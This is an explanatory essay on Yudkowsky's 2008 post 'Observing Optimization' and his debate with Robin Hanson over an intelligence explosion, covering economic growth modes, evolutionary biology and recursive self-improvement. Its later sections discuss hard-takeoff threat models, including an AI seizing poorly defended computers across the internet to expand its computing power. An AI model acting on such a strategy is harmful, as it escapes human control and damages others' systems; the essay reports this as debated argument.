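# Yudkowsky's "Observing Optimization" and the 2008 debate over an intelligence explosion

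## How Hanson and Yudkowsky came to disagree about history (June to November 2008)

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of artificial intelligence, published the post "Observing Optimization" on the blog Overcoming Bias on 21 November 2008, during a debate with the economist Robin Hanson over whether an AI could improve itself suddenly and overtake the rest of the world. In the post, he addresses only whether his account of how evolution and human thought find good designs makes predictions about the past that can be checked against the historical record. Hanson had said in June that it did, and that the record gave it little support. Yudkowsky replied that counts of animals, people or goods are poor measures of what his account describes.

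Hanson taught economics at George Mason University, after training in physics and philosophy and nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the organization now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked on how to give a powerful AI goals that are safe for people. Both wrote for Overcoming Bias, a group blog about the systemic mistakes humans make, according to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page. *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) dates their debate on the blog from June to December 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the posts with a selection of the comments ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise to power).

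In *Setting the Stage* (18 November 2008), Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on, including that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that programmers might write it by hand or copy it from scans of a human brain, and that long historical trends were only suggestive. Their largest disagreement was about whether a single hand-coded AI could go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance of this below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%. If this can happen, the goals of the first AI to do it matter to everyone; otherwise, AI will arrive in a world of many competitors who can check and copy one another. Yudkowsky commented that the idea was older than he was, and credited I. J. Good with the notion of an "intelligence explosion", in which a smart mind makes itself smarter still.

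### Hanson's growth modes

People who forecast by imagining each step of a plan, which psychologists call taking an inside view, tend to overlook how quickly errors pile up. They often do better with an outside view, which looks at how similar cases turned out. In *Outside View of Singularity*, posted on 20 June, Hanson (2008) complained that nearly everything written about a future leap in technology took the inside view, and he tried the outside view instead. He argued that total growth had kept to steady rates for very long periods, and that rare transitions had then switched it to a much faster rate. He called each of these transitions a singularity. The steady period that follows one is a growth mode, and he counted perhaps four.

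| Growth mode | Began (years ago) | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 600 million | about 37 million years | none given |
| Humans (hunting) | 2 million | about 250,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 10,000 | about 900 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 200 | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The doubling times for hunting, farming and industry come from *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's article in the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum. The figure for brains follows from the sixteen doublings Hanson counted between the first animals and the first humans, and the speed-up of 150 follows from that figure.

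If the next transition resembles those that began farming and industry, growth will speed up by between 60 and 250 times, and Hanson concluded that the world economy would double every week to a month. (Dividing fifteen years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months, a little slower than the printed range.) The date is less certain. The economy doubled about nine times under hunting, seven under farming and ten so far under industry, so if modes last for similar numbers of doublings, a transition already looks due. If the brain era is the better guide, it should come by around 2075. Hanson thought the article's opening was put "a bit too boldly". The magazine had printed that the discontinuity would be more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, whereas the draft had said that it might be just as dramatic.

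The evidence for the older rows of the table is thin. Hanson calculated the hunting rate by assuming steady growth between two population estimates, 10,000 protohumans at the start and 4 million people at the end. The quantity that doubles also changes between rows, from brains to people to economic output. Hanson called the earliest transitions very speculative.

There is also some doubt whether growth came in separate modes at all. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took estimates of world product reaching back into prehistory and found that three exponential modes described them reasonably well. In the simplest version of such a model, output is a sum of terms that each grow at a constant rate:

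Y(t) = a₁e^(r₁t) + a₂e^(r₂t) + a₃e^(r₃t)

All the terms are present from the beginning. The slowest-growing one starts out largest and dominates until a faster one overtakes it, which looks like a revolution. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, instead fitted a single accelerating curve in which the growth rate rises with the size of the economy, Y, roughly as Y^B. With data since 10,000 BCE, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by nearly half. On a suitably scaled chart, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appear only as gentle undulations. Growth still accelerates in Roodman's model, but there is no series of jumps to use in projecting the size of the next one.

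Hanson used a different pattern to predict who would gain from fast growth. Early adopters of a new growth mode had always benefited, but by less each time. He suggested that this was because fewer generations now pass in each doubling time, people have become better at sharing information without displacing one another, and interdependent competitors tend to rise together. Britain began the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained a great deal on outsiders. Hanson therefore expected moderate inequality from the next transition and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world".

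### Yudkowsky's search for designs

On 23 June 2008, Yudkowsky offered a rival interpretation of the same history in "Optimization and the Singularity", which Hanson and Yudkowsky later retitled "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion". He used "optimization" to mean hitting a small target in a large space of possibilities. Randomly rearranging a car's parts will almost never produce something that travels, so a process that reliably produces cars is doing a great deal of optimization. Yudkowsky counted both natural selection and human intelligence as optimization processes, though he granted that neither optimizes perfectly.

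Yudkowsky measured optimization in bits in *The First World Takeover* (19 November). A design with forty bits of optimization is so rare that blind sampling would need about a trillion (2⁴⁰) tries to find one. Before life began, he wrote, there was only blind sampling. A star that burned longer than its neighbours did not pass that trait on to other stars. Then a molecule formed that could copy itself. If it had a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies, an observer sampling at random would now have a 1 in 10²⁰ chance of finding one. Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. The errors produced slightly different designs, the better ones multiplied, and errors in copying those produced further variations.

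In Yudkowsky's account, the total mass of living matter is only a measure of evolution's progress. He imagined replacing several tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells. Anyone tracking biomass would record a setback, even though evolution's search would have advanced by billions of years. The lost mass would return after a handful of doublings.

The June post also distinguishes an object level from a meta level. The object level consists of the things that a process designs or improves, such as cats, butterflies and bridges. The meta level is the process itself, either natural selection or the human brain. A cat is vastly more complicated than the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection that produced it, but cats do not improve that cycle. A cat's brain learns, but what it has learned is lost when the cat dies. Human brains, by contrast, can design almost anything,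 and language and writing let the results accumulate. Even so, people have not redesigned the brain, and the inventors of agriculture had the same cerebellum as a modern engineer.

Yudkowsky held that the optimizers had worked at a constant rate, with some exceptions. Sex changed how natural selection itself works, by recombining genes, and he put cells and DNA in the same class. Writing and science changed how people think, though these changes were shallow compared with the brain. After such a change, he wrote, "the history of optimization enters a new epoch and everything proceeds faster from there". Even when the optimizers stayed the same, their products improved at an accelerating pace, because one invention opens the way to others. He compared this to a search that leaps from island to island, where good islands tend to lie near better ones but the jumper's legs stay the same.

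This is why Yudkowsky thought Hanson had drawn the wrong graph. A plot of products against time is reliable while the optimizer stays the same. He wanted to plot optimized products against the optimization power put in, because that relation might survive a change in the optimizer. If an AI rewrote its own thinking algorithms, the input would begin to change, and the old curve over time would be no guide. By contrast, he could believe that a series of drugs that each added five IQ points would lead to an economy that doubled every seven years or so. He thought a one-month doubling time was far too slow a forecast for the AI and far too fast for the drugs.

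### Hanson's test

Hanson answered the same day. Hanson (2008), in *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, began by rejecting the last complaint: the growth forecast was unconditional, covering whatever innovation came next, and did not imply that every innovation would have the same effect. The rest of the reply turned Yudkowsky's story into a theory with consequences. As Hanson read it, three kinds of innovation set the rate at which capability grows, in this order of importance:

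1. a new dominant optimizer, such as natural selection, brains with culture, or a full AI;
2. an improvement to the workings of an existing optimizer, such as cells, sex, writing or science;
3. an object-level invention that opens the way to others.

Hanson inferred from this ranking that the largest jumps in growth should coincide with the start of natural selection and of human culture. Much smaller jumps should coincide with the appearance of cells and sex in biology, and of writing and science among humans. All other jumps should be smaller still.

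Hanson checked Yudkowsky's ranking against a published list of the main dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells 3.8 billion years ago, filamentous bacteria at 3.5 billion, single-celled organisms with complex cells at 1.8 billion, sexual ones at 1.1 billion and many-celled animals at 0.6 billion. Perhaps two of the five, cells and sex, were improvements to an existing optimizer, and none was a new optimizer. Hanson added that human culture left nothing remotely as noticeable. Hanson concluded only that the data did not strongly support the ranking, but even that gives the test too much credit. The list starts with the first cells and ends 600 million years ago, so it leaves out both the origin of natural selection and the arrival of humans, the events that Yudkowsky ranked highest. Readers objected below the post that the human presence is conspicuous, and one pointed to the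 large animals that vanished from North America at roughly the time people appeared there. Hanson later gave natural selection a higher place. *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?* opens its list of great jumps in the rate of innovation with natural selection, which raised that rate from basically zero.

Hanson had more confidence in the recent record. The transitions to humans, farming and industry looked similar in size, whereas Yudkowsky's ranking implied that the first should be far larger than the other two. This is a better test, but measuring the transition to humans depends on comparing the growth of brains with the growth of a population.

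Hanson had a stronger case on causes. Hanson granted that writing had arrived at roughly the same time as farming, but found it implausible that writing had caused farming, since few people could write and their writing did little to improve crops. (Writing in fact came thousands of years after farming, which strengthens Hanson's point.) Hanson thought it more plausible that people had slowly built up skill with plants and animals until they knew enough to live in one place. Scientific thinking had also appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution. Hanson guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which only a large and dense enough economy could support. If changes to the meta level mattered less in the past than Yudkowsky supposed, then an AI's ability to rewrite itself might matter less too. The AI could have full access to its own workings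 but lack the wisdom to improve them.

Yudkowsky replied in a comment that Hanson was overinterpreting him somewhat, and that he had not thought of farming as a major innovation. He then worked out how it would fit his view. Evolution gave humans language and foresight, and they discovered that sowing seeds produces food months later. This discovery did not change the optimizer, but it replaced well-fed hunters with a hundred times as many badly fed farmers, so many more brains were at work, each perhaps slightly worse. Surplus crops later supported tax collectors, cities and specialists, and people in the cities invented writing.

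The comment fits farming into the theory but weakens the theory somewhat. If an invention affects the meta level merely by feeding more people, the line between the levels is less sharp than it looked in June, and a great many inventions belong to both levels. Hanson raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's claim that everything goes faster after a change to the meta level. He asked whether Yudkowsky now meant that such changes need not match the times when growth visibly sped up. He also asked why, if past speed-ups had no relation to such changes, anyone should worry that a future change would cause a speed-up.

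### The weak inside view

Hanson returned to the subject on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company plans to improve a set of tools that help improve one another, keep the results to itself, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. Few investors would believe the plan. Hanson asked what made the same story more reasonable when a small team of AI minds replaced the company.

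On 18 November, Yudkowsky replied on method in *The Weak Inside View*. He recalled a conversation at Oxford in which Hanson had proposed checking Yudkowsky's theory against past growth curves. This had surprised Yudkowsky, who had never thought that his view should yield numbers. He explained why it did not by sorting problems according to how much we know about their causes. When every part behaves predictably, as in a moon rocket, engineers can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. When a problem belongs to a large family with similar causes and people are prone to optimism, past cases are a better guide than any detailed plan. But some events are new and change the causes that produced the past record. For these he recommended a weak inside view, which means picturing the causal process and drawing loose, qualitative conclusions only where one side has much stronger support.

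Yudkowsky's example was Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. He would not bet against someone who in 2008 extended the trend to 2015. But human engineers produced that trend, and they all think at about the same speed. If better-designed minds that ran a million times faster replaced them, he argued, progress ought to speed up. He would not say by how much, or even that the new growth would be exponential, since computing power might rise rapidly to the limits of physics and stop there.

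The argument exposes a gap in Hanson's method, which cannot itself establish which past cases count as similar. Yudkowsky later called the resulting dispute "reference class tennis", in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. One person groups self-improving AI with farming and industry, another groups it with prophecies of a new world, and they get different forecasts. But the weak inside view is hard to test against any growth record, because it predicts only "faster".

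Hanson was not certain that the trend would continue. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes ended, he put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half. But he rejected the contrast between "surface" trends and "deep" causes. He wrote in *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (19 November) that every way of thinking leaves out details. The colour of a hammer, for example, is irrelevant to someone packing a tool kit but important to someone decorating a wall. He thought an abstraction should be judged by whether it suits its purpose, and thousands of researchers had tried out those of growth economics over decades. Yudkowsky could offer no comparable record for the weak inside view. He had tried to think of a past case in which a trend and a lopsided causal argument supported opposite conclusions and found it hard, "but perhaps I only lack history".

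## What "Observing Optimization" says (21 November 2008)

Yudkowsky responded in "Observing Optimization" five months after Hanson tried to test his account against history. He called the attempt virtuous but said the matter looked much more complicated to him. Hanson's predictions concerned jumps in a "capability growth rate", and Yudkowsky asked what that rate was.

### Better designs, fewer wolves

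His first example was a predator with a fixed supply of prey. Suppose a new kind of wolf is 20% better at hunting but burns 10% more energy a day. While the two kinds hunt side by side, the new wolf's extra catch more than makes up for the extra energy it burns, so it leaves more offspring and displaces the old kind. But because the prey supply is fixed, prey that fed 1,000 of the old wolves will feed only about 909 of the new ones (1,000 divided by 1.1), and the population ends up about 9% smaller.

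Yudkowsky thought much of human history might look similar. Many inventions were deadlier weapons, which would if anything reduce the number of people a region could support. He thought they more likely had no lasting effect on population, since a smaller population has more food per person and so grows back. He also recalled a talk by either Warren Buffett or Charles Munger, the investors, about industries where technical progress is bad news. A firm spends a few million dollars to cut its production costs by 30%, its competitors do the same, and customers get the whole gain.

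The factory example is weaker than the other two. It shows that profits are a poor measure of progress, but Hanson's figures for the industrial era track economic output. A cheaper way of making things raises output, because the same labour and materials yield more goods. The wolf and weapons examples are better objections to the older part of Hanson's series, which counts brains and people.

Yudkowsky again credited farming with putting more brains to work and, above all, with supporting specialists. In his scheme, population is one of the resources that go into the search for designs, but he wanted to measure the speed of the search itself, which he called "the optimization velocity of information". He wrote that knowledge does eventually become power, but only at the end of a very long process. For natural selection, he proposed to measure velocity by how long a new adaptation takes to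 replace an old one after conditions change.

### Williams on progress

Yudkowsky wrote that before the 1960s, biologists widely assumed that evolution progressed over time, with modern humans at its peak. The evolutionary biologist George Williams attacked this assumption in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966), spending most of a chapter on the usual measures of progress.

One of those measures was the complexity of an animal's body. A frog might seem more advanced than a mammal on this measure, since its genes must specify a tadpole as well as an adult. Williams replied that a liver fluke, a supposedly simple parasite, has a far more complex life cycle than a frog. It starts as a swimming larva that burrows into a snail, where it passes through two more forms that both multiply without sex. The next form has a tail and leaves the snail, then swims to a blade of grass and becomes dormant.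 When a sheep eats the grass, the parasite hatches and grows into an adult. Williams also noted that fishery biologists feared "archaic" fishes such as the bowfin and the lamprey because they competed effectively with other species.

Williams's argument supports Yudkowsky's doubts about Hanson's measure, but it also creates a problem for his own, replacement time. Williams asked whether a historical trend in some group of animals was an improvement or merely replaced some adaptations with others as conditions changed. A species that keeps adapting to a changing parasite may replace its genes quickly for millions of years without becoming better designed in any general sense. We therefore can't tell how far the search has advanced from replacement time, which measures only how fast selection works.

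### What sex should change

Yudkowsky's main example of a change to the meta level in biology was sex, which recombines two parents' genes. He expected it to let new adaptations replace old ones faster and in greater numbers, and to let organisms maintain more genetic information despite damage from mutations.

Laboratory experiments support the first prediction, at least on speed. The review *Microbial Experimental Evolution* describes one with baker's yeast, which can reproduce with or without sex. The experimenters kept six populations that mated every 90 generations and twelve that never mated, each with an effective size of about 100,000 cells. After about 1,000 generations, the sexual populations had gained significantly more fitness, meaning they outgrew the common ancestor by a wider margin.

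The experimenters also sequenced DNA from four populations of each kind. In the asexual populations, 143 of the 183 mutations they detected (78%) spread through the whole population. In the sexual ones, only 27 of 167 did (16%). The asexual populations had accumulated many useless mutations and some harmful ones, which spread because they were in the same genomes as helpful ones. In the sexual populations, recombination separated the helpful mutations from the rest. The asexual populations changed more in their DNA but adapted more slowly, so even a count of genetic changes can be a misleading measure of optimization.

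Other studies found an effect in the same direction but stress different causes. In *Sex enhances adaptation by unlinking beneficial from detrimental mutations*, Gray and Goddard (2012) followed yeast populations that differed only in whether they could have sex through 300 generations and eleven rounds of mating. They attributed the advantage of sex to the separation of helpful mutations from harmful ones. *Sex initiates adaptive evolution by recombination between beneficial loci* reports that in algae-eating animals kept in salty water with little food, sex sped up the earliest stage of adaptation by bringing helpful gene variants together.

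The second prediction has support from theory. Krug (2018), in *Population Genetics and Evolution*, describes a process called Muller's ratchet, after the geneticist Hermann Muller. In a population without sex, the average number of individuals that carry no harmful mutations is

n₀ = N e^(−U/s)

where N is the population size, U is the number of new harmful mutations per individual in each generation, and s is the fraction of fitness that each one costs. With a million individuals, U = 0.1 and s = 0.01, about 45 individuals are free of harmful mutations. If the organism had twice as much useful DNA, U would double to 0.2 and the average would fall to 0.002. The mutation-free class would soon die out, and asexual reproduction could not restore it. The class with one harmful mutation would then be the best left, until it died out too. Two sexual parents with harmful mutations in different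 places can have offspring with neither, which can halt the decline. This is the higher ceiling on genetic information that Yudkowsky expected.

None of this shows how much evolution sped up when sex first appeared, over a billion years ago, in organisms very unlike modern yeast. Yudkowsky said he would be surprised if sex had made no difference to the speed of evolution, but he called the step from there to faster progress in the fossil record "tentative, difficult, and controversial". For example, it is unclear whether sex should produce more new species or fewer, and Yudkowsky did not try to settle the question. Faster adaptation suggests more, but a sexual population keeps mixing its genes, which may keep it from diverging as asexual lineages would.

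### The Cambrian explosion

Most of the major animal groups appear in the fossil record within a fairly short time around the start of the Cambrian period, some 539 million years ago. Yudkowsky recalled, without citing a source, a dispute over this "sudden burst of creativity". One side asked why evolution had been so much slower since. The other answered that the ancestors of today's groups did not differ much at the time, and that their differences look momentous only because we know what their descendants became. On this view, adaptation was no faster then than it is now.

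Biologists have since tried to measure the speed by placing changes in genes or body traits on a dated family tree and dividing the number of changes on each branch by the branch's length in years. *Metazoan diversification characterized by elevated rates of evolution* (Guo, Roper-Smith and colleagues, 2026) did this with 203 genes and 2,232 traits from 16 major animal groups. Genes changed fastest in the middle of the Ediacaran, the period before the Cambrian. Traits changed fastest from the end of the Ediacaran to the very beginning of the Cambrian. Peak rates were generally about ten times the background rate, although the branch leading to arthropods (insects, spiders, crustaceans and their relatives) reached 91 times the average.

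An earlier study of arthropods by Lee and colleagues had also found very fast early change, followed by much slower change after the Cambrian. Guo and colleagues found that arthropods were not typical of animals as a whole, and they had "no confidence" in the apparent slowdown. Most of the lineages in their tree arose between 600 and 500 million years ago. The later branches are long, so averaging the rate over each one hides any short burst of change. Another difficulty, according to *Survival and selection biases in early animal evolution*, is that family trees built from the DNA of living species leave out every lineage that died out, so they cannot show how often new species really formed.

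There is good evidence that animal evolution accelerated before the Cambrian, but not that it later slowed down. Yudkowsky remembered a claim that the speed was unremarkable by modern standards, and that question remains open. The acceleration does not help Hanson's test either way, because the list of events he used puts the appearance of sexual organisms about half a billion years earlier.

The same measurements do support Yudkowsky's more general point about delay. Traits for feeding and movement were evolving quickly by the end of the Ediacaran, but burrowing animals churned up the sea floor later, in the Cambrian, and the great increase in species also came later. Guo and colleagues note that this lag is unavoidable, since a trait must evolve before it can affect the environment. Dating the innovations by their visible consequences would therefore put them too late.

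### Population size and the speed of evolution

Yudkowsky admitted that his theory had many unknown quantities, including the effect of population size. A larger population of wolves produces more mutations, but he did not know how much this would speed up natural selection. Later the same day, in "Life's Story Continues", he offered a guess. He assumed that the population was too small for every possible mutation to occur in each generation, and that the benefits of mutations followed an exponential distribution, in which large benefits are much rarer than small ones. The speed of evolution should then rise with the logarithm of population size, until the population has thoroughly explored the nearby possibilities. Going from 10,000 individuals to 100 million would only double the speed. He said that he was "eyeballing" the answer and that a laboratory could test it.

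Population geneticists had already worked on the problem, mostly for asexual populations. In Krug's basic model, a new helpful mutation usually disappears by chance while still rare. If it raises reproduction by a small fraction s, its chance of surviving this early stage is about s. The average wait for the next successful mutation is 1/(NsU) generations, where U is now the rate of helpful mutations. A successful mutation then takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to spread through the population. The table applies these formulas to mutations that each give a 1% advantage and arise in one individual per million in each generation. The speeds come from Krug's approximate formula for populations of any size.

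| Population | Wait for the next successful mutation (generations) | Time for it to take over (generations) | Relative speed of adaptation | Relative speed under Yudkowsky's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 million | 100 | 2,800 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 100 million | 1 | 3,700 | 16 | 2 |

In the smallest population, each mutation usually takes over before the next one gets started. Speed is then proportional to population size, because twice as many individuals produce twice as many mutations. In the largest population, thousands of successful mutations get started in the time it takes one to take over. Without sex, mutations in different individuals cannot combine, so their carriers compete and most mutations are lost. Biologists call this clonal interference. Once it dominates, speed rises only logarithmically with population size.

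Yudkowsky's guess was therefore roughly right for large asexual populations and far off for small ones. *Asymptotic behavior of the rate of adaptation* (2007) proves that if some mutations are helpful, the speed of adaptation in large enough asexual populations grows almost as fast as the logarithm of population size, or faster. *The Speed of Adaptation in Large Asexual Populations* uses the same exponential distribution as Yudkowsky and finds that the average benefit of the winning mutations grows with the logarithm of population size. This may be close to what he had in mind, since the best of many draws from an exponential distribution also grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

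Experiments that vary population size broadly agree with the theory, according to Krug. The best-known evidence of clonal interference comes from an experiment that the biologist Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli*. Each population averages about 33 million cells, and at that size a mutation takes about 2,000 times as long to spread through the population as the next one takes to appear. DNA from the first 60,000 generations shows massive interference. *The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus* followed 118 lineages, some of which went through a narrower bottleneck than others at each transfer. Average fitness rose from 1 to 1.48 in the wide-bottleneck lineages and to 1.38 in the narrow-bottleneck ones.

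Gains in the fungus experiment also shrank over time. Yudkowsky had reasoned that improvement would accumulate steadily if the population stayed the same size and good designs always had equally promising neighbours. In long experiments, however, fitness rises more and more slowly. Biologists attribute this to helpful mutations typically bringing smaller benefits over time.

The logarithmic rule describes asexual microbes in a well-mixed flask. If it also held for humans and wolves, population would be a very poor guide to the speed of evolution. The 400-fold rise in population over Hanson's hunting era would have sped up human genetic evolution by only 65%. But Krug reports that even a little recombination speeds up adaptation substantially, and that when individuals compete only with their neighbours, the speed reaches a fixed limit however large the population grows. *Embracing Complexity*,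 a review of experiments on sexual yeast populations with plenty of genetic variety, finds that selection acts first on variants already present and that new mutations matter less. There is therefore no simple formula for the effect Yudkowsky asked about in wolves.

### Describing growth and explaining it

Yudkowsky ended the post by comparing his aims with Hanson's. He wanted to understand what was going on in the history of life before seeing whether he could derive any surprising facts about the past. He argued that Hanson's growth modes describe what happened without explaining it. In his view, they do not show whether an innovation such as farming changed how fast people produced the later innovations that started industry, so they cannot contradict a theory about that speed. But if Hanson had a simpler causal model that fitted the data well and made testable predictions, Yudkowsky wrote,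 "then I may have to discard my own attempts at theorizing".

This is fair to the table of doubling times but not to everything Hanson had written. In June, he had also sketched causes: accumulated skill for farming and networks of specialists for industry. "Observing Optimization" does not answer these explanations, which competed directly with Yudkowsky's emphasis on writing and science.

The post shows that Hanson's test was indirect. The number of animals or people can jump without a jump in optimization velocity, and vice versa. But this also weakens any support Yudkowsky could draw from history. In June he had written that everything goes faster after a change to the meta level. If the growth record cannot be evidence against that claim, it cannot be evidence for it either. Yudkowsky had no other measurements of optimization velocity in the distant past, only an argument about how sex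 or writing ought to work. The yeast experiments have since strengthened the part of that argument about sex.

Hanson made much the same objection in the comments on the post. He hoped that if Yudkowsky could not connect his abstractions to the historical record, he had some other data to connect them to, because otherwise Hanson could not see how he could have much confidence in them. Yudkowsky replied that this depended on how much he tried to conclude from them. He would need a close fit to data to predict that growth would be exponential and to put bounds on its doubling time. He said he needed much less to answer obvious questions, such as whether to expect fossil rabbits from before the Cambrian, or whether optimization curves fall within "the narrow range that would permit a smooth soft takeoff", meaning a rise of AI slow enough for people and institutions to follow.

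Coarse questions need less data, but these two differ. A rabbit from before the Cambrian would contradict what biologists know about the order in which animals evolved. The second question depends on how much an AI improves with each unit of effort, and Yudkowsky had just listed the curve relating effort to results among the unknowns in his theory. The answer is obvious only if the range of curves that permit a soft takeoff is narrow compared with the uncertainty about the curve. He did not argue for this until the days that followed.

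Hanson suggested a pause until Yudkowsky was ready to make his key argument directly. Yudkowsky preferred to go step by step and settle each possible disagreement before moving on. He worried that people who start from the disputed conclusion and work backwards will end up rationalizing. Hanson answered that at a talk he waits for the speaker's main point and then challenges only what matters to it, since most of what people say is irrelevant to it. He said he would be "very surprised indeed" if everything Yudkowsky had said so far turned out to matter.

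## From the history of evolution to a prediction of hard takeoff (November and December 2008)

Yudkowsky spent the next two weeks building up to the argument Hanson had asked for. In *Life's Story Continues*, posted later on 21 November, he split optimization velocity into three parts. Slope is the number and quality of better designs close to the current one. Resources are what the search has to work with, such as the animals in a population or the computing power of a machine. Efficiency is how much searching the process gets out of those resources, and it depends on the optimizer's design.

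He then reviewed the fossil events that Hanson had checked in June. Cells mainly improved the slope, since a cell's boundary keeps the products of useful chemistry beside the genes responsible for them. Many-celled animals opened up a huge range of new designs without changing how evolution worked. Sex remained his best example of a change to the meta level. He wrote only "Meh, so what" about filamentous bacteria and the first complex cells. DNA was hard to place because it both made new designs possible and copied information more accurately, and he joked that his abstractions were already breaking down.

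Yudkowsky argued that object-level innovations matter as well as changes to the meta level. Meta-level changes are rare, so the record mostly shows one object-level innovation opening the way to others, some of them enormous. Meta-level changes can be rare and still powerful, he argued, because evolution cannot plan, and a trait that speeds up evolution will spread only if it also helps its carriers within a generation or two. His thesis was about what would happen once an optimizer could redesign itself: "just imagine what's going to happen when we add recursion".

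Hanson agreed that an innovation's importance depends on much more than its level. But this version of the theory is harder to test, because if a large jump can come from either level, a list of large jumps cannot count against it. Yudkowsky needed more specific evidence from the past to predict a hard takeoff, and he found it in the human brain.

### Chimpanzees and humans

*Surprised by Brains* (23 November) is a dialogue between two observers who have never seen an intelligent being and are watching the first humans. The Believer expects brains to design things about a thousand times faster than natural selection does. The Skeptic finds this absurd, and adds that chimpanzees, which share 95% of their genome with humans, should do 95% as well. The Skeptic's caution is reasonable but badly wrong. However, Yudkowsky chose a case in which the Believer was right, so the dialogue is not evidence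 of how often such caution fails.

His evidence was that evolution got from ape to human with modest changes. By his figures, the human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and is three times as large as expected for a primate of our body size, with a prefrontal cortex six times as large as expected. Neuroscientists dispute the prefrontal figure. They have since counted about 86 billion neurons in the human brain, roughly the number expected in a primate brain of that size. This fits the claim that the basic design changed little, though cell counts don't show how much the wiring changed.

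Yudkowsky inferred that the search for better brains had not met diminishing returns, at least up to the human level. The step from chimpanzee to human did not take a hundred times the computing power or a thousand times the genes, and later steps in human ancestry did not take ten times as long as earlier ones. He knew that brain genes had come under stronger selection in our ancestors, but he did not think it was a thousand times stronger. Hanson replied that a fourfold difference in brain size was "far from sufficient" to rule out diminishing returns. Yudkowsky later clarified that he expected diminishing returns eventually, but not before the human level.

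The evidence counts against a steep fall in returns. A moderate fall is harder to rule out, because stronger selection can keep progress steady while each step gets harder. *New report*, which outlines Yudkowsky's 2013 paper on the same subject, says selection pressures probably increased over human ancestry. In 2008 he had assumed constant pressure, which was more convenient for his argument.

Yudkowsky thought jumps like the human one could come from cascades, cycles, insight or recursion. In a cascade, one improvement leads to a different one, as farming led to writing. In a cycle, the same kind of step repeats, each building on the result of the last. An insight such as calculus makes a whole class of problems easier to solve. In recursion, an optimizer redesigns itself.

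### Stop or explode

Yudkowsky put the pieces together in *Recursive Self-Improvement* (1 December) and *Hard Takeoff* (2 December). He predicted that an AI would at some point become far more capable than anything else around, within weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His argument went as follows:

1. Natural selection worked on brains with roughly constant strength, and brains improved at a steady or slightly accelerating pace.
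2. Human brains then stayed about the same for ten thousand years, and technology grew exponentially or faster.
3. An AI that rewrites its own thinking algorithms feeds its output back into the optimizer, which evolution and human inventors never did.
4. With that loop closed, progress should either peter out quickly or explode.

A soft takeoff would need exactly the right law of diminishing returns. He called this the "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole".

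To show how feedback can die out, Yudkowsky described an optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster. Suppose it works on its own code and becomes 20% faster. It can now find 20% more improvements in the same time, which adds a fifth of the original gain, or 4%. The next round adds a fifth of that. The total speed-up goes from 20% to 24% to 24.8% and never passes 25%. The multiplication factor k, the average number of further improvements that one improvement sets off, is 0.2.

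Eurisko, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s, got further. It used rules of thumb to design things like fleets for a war game, and it could revise those rules, including the rules for revising rules. It won a championship in the war game, then ran out of useful changes to make to itself. Yudkowsky attributed this to a lack of insight. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation, which had led Lenat to start Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of everyday knowledge.

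Yudkowsky took k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of further atoms that one splitting atom causes to split. In Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago in 1942, the neutron count rose and levelled off each time the team pulled the control rod out a little. When Fermi then had the rod pulled out another twelve inches, k reached 1.0006 and the count doubled every two minutes. If k had been 0.9994, one split atom would have led to about 1,700 in all before the reaction died out. A small change in a design can therefore greatly change what it does.

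The analogy works only while k stays above 1. Yudkowsky pointed out that uranium atoms are all alike, but a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. If an AI finds the easy improvements first, k will fall, and after a burst of progress it may drop below 1.

*Hard Takeoff* gives reasons why k might rise instead. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that, running on a thousand processors, would need fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind. The AI could then take over poorly defended computers across the internet, or rent more computers. Ten thousand times the computing power might speed up its search only tenfold, but every later improvement would then run on all the new hardware. He contrasted this with human ancestors, whose brains grew fivefold in about five million years. He also expected a jump when an AI learned enough to do AI research itself.

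### What feedback does to a growth curve

Yudkowsky expressed recursion as a change of equation. If progress used to depend on time, y = F(t), it now depends on what the process has already achieved:

dy/dt = F(y)

An investor who spends the interest on a bond earns the same amount every year, so total earnings rise in a straight line. If the investor buys more bonds with the interest instead, earnings grow exponentially. Yudkowsky did not think anyone could solve the growth equations for a real AI.

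A simple family of equations shows how much the result depends on returns. Let y be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and let dy/dt = y^p. When p is positive, ability feeds back into progress. Doubling the AI's ability doubles its rate of improvement if p = 1, and less than doubles it if p is lower.

| p | y at t = 10 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 |
| 0.9 | 1,024 |
| 1 | about 22,000 |
| 1.1 | infinite, reached at t = 10 |
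| 1.5 | infinite, reached at t = 2 |

Exponential growth requires p to be exactly 1, as the keyhole image suggests, but a soft takeoff can be slower than exponential. If p is 0.5 or 0.9, the AI keeps improving without limit while its percentage rate of growth gradually falls. Yudkowsky wrote in a comment that with sublinear returns, the version with feedback can be slower than the one without.

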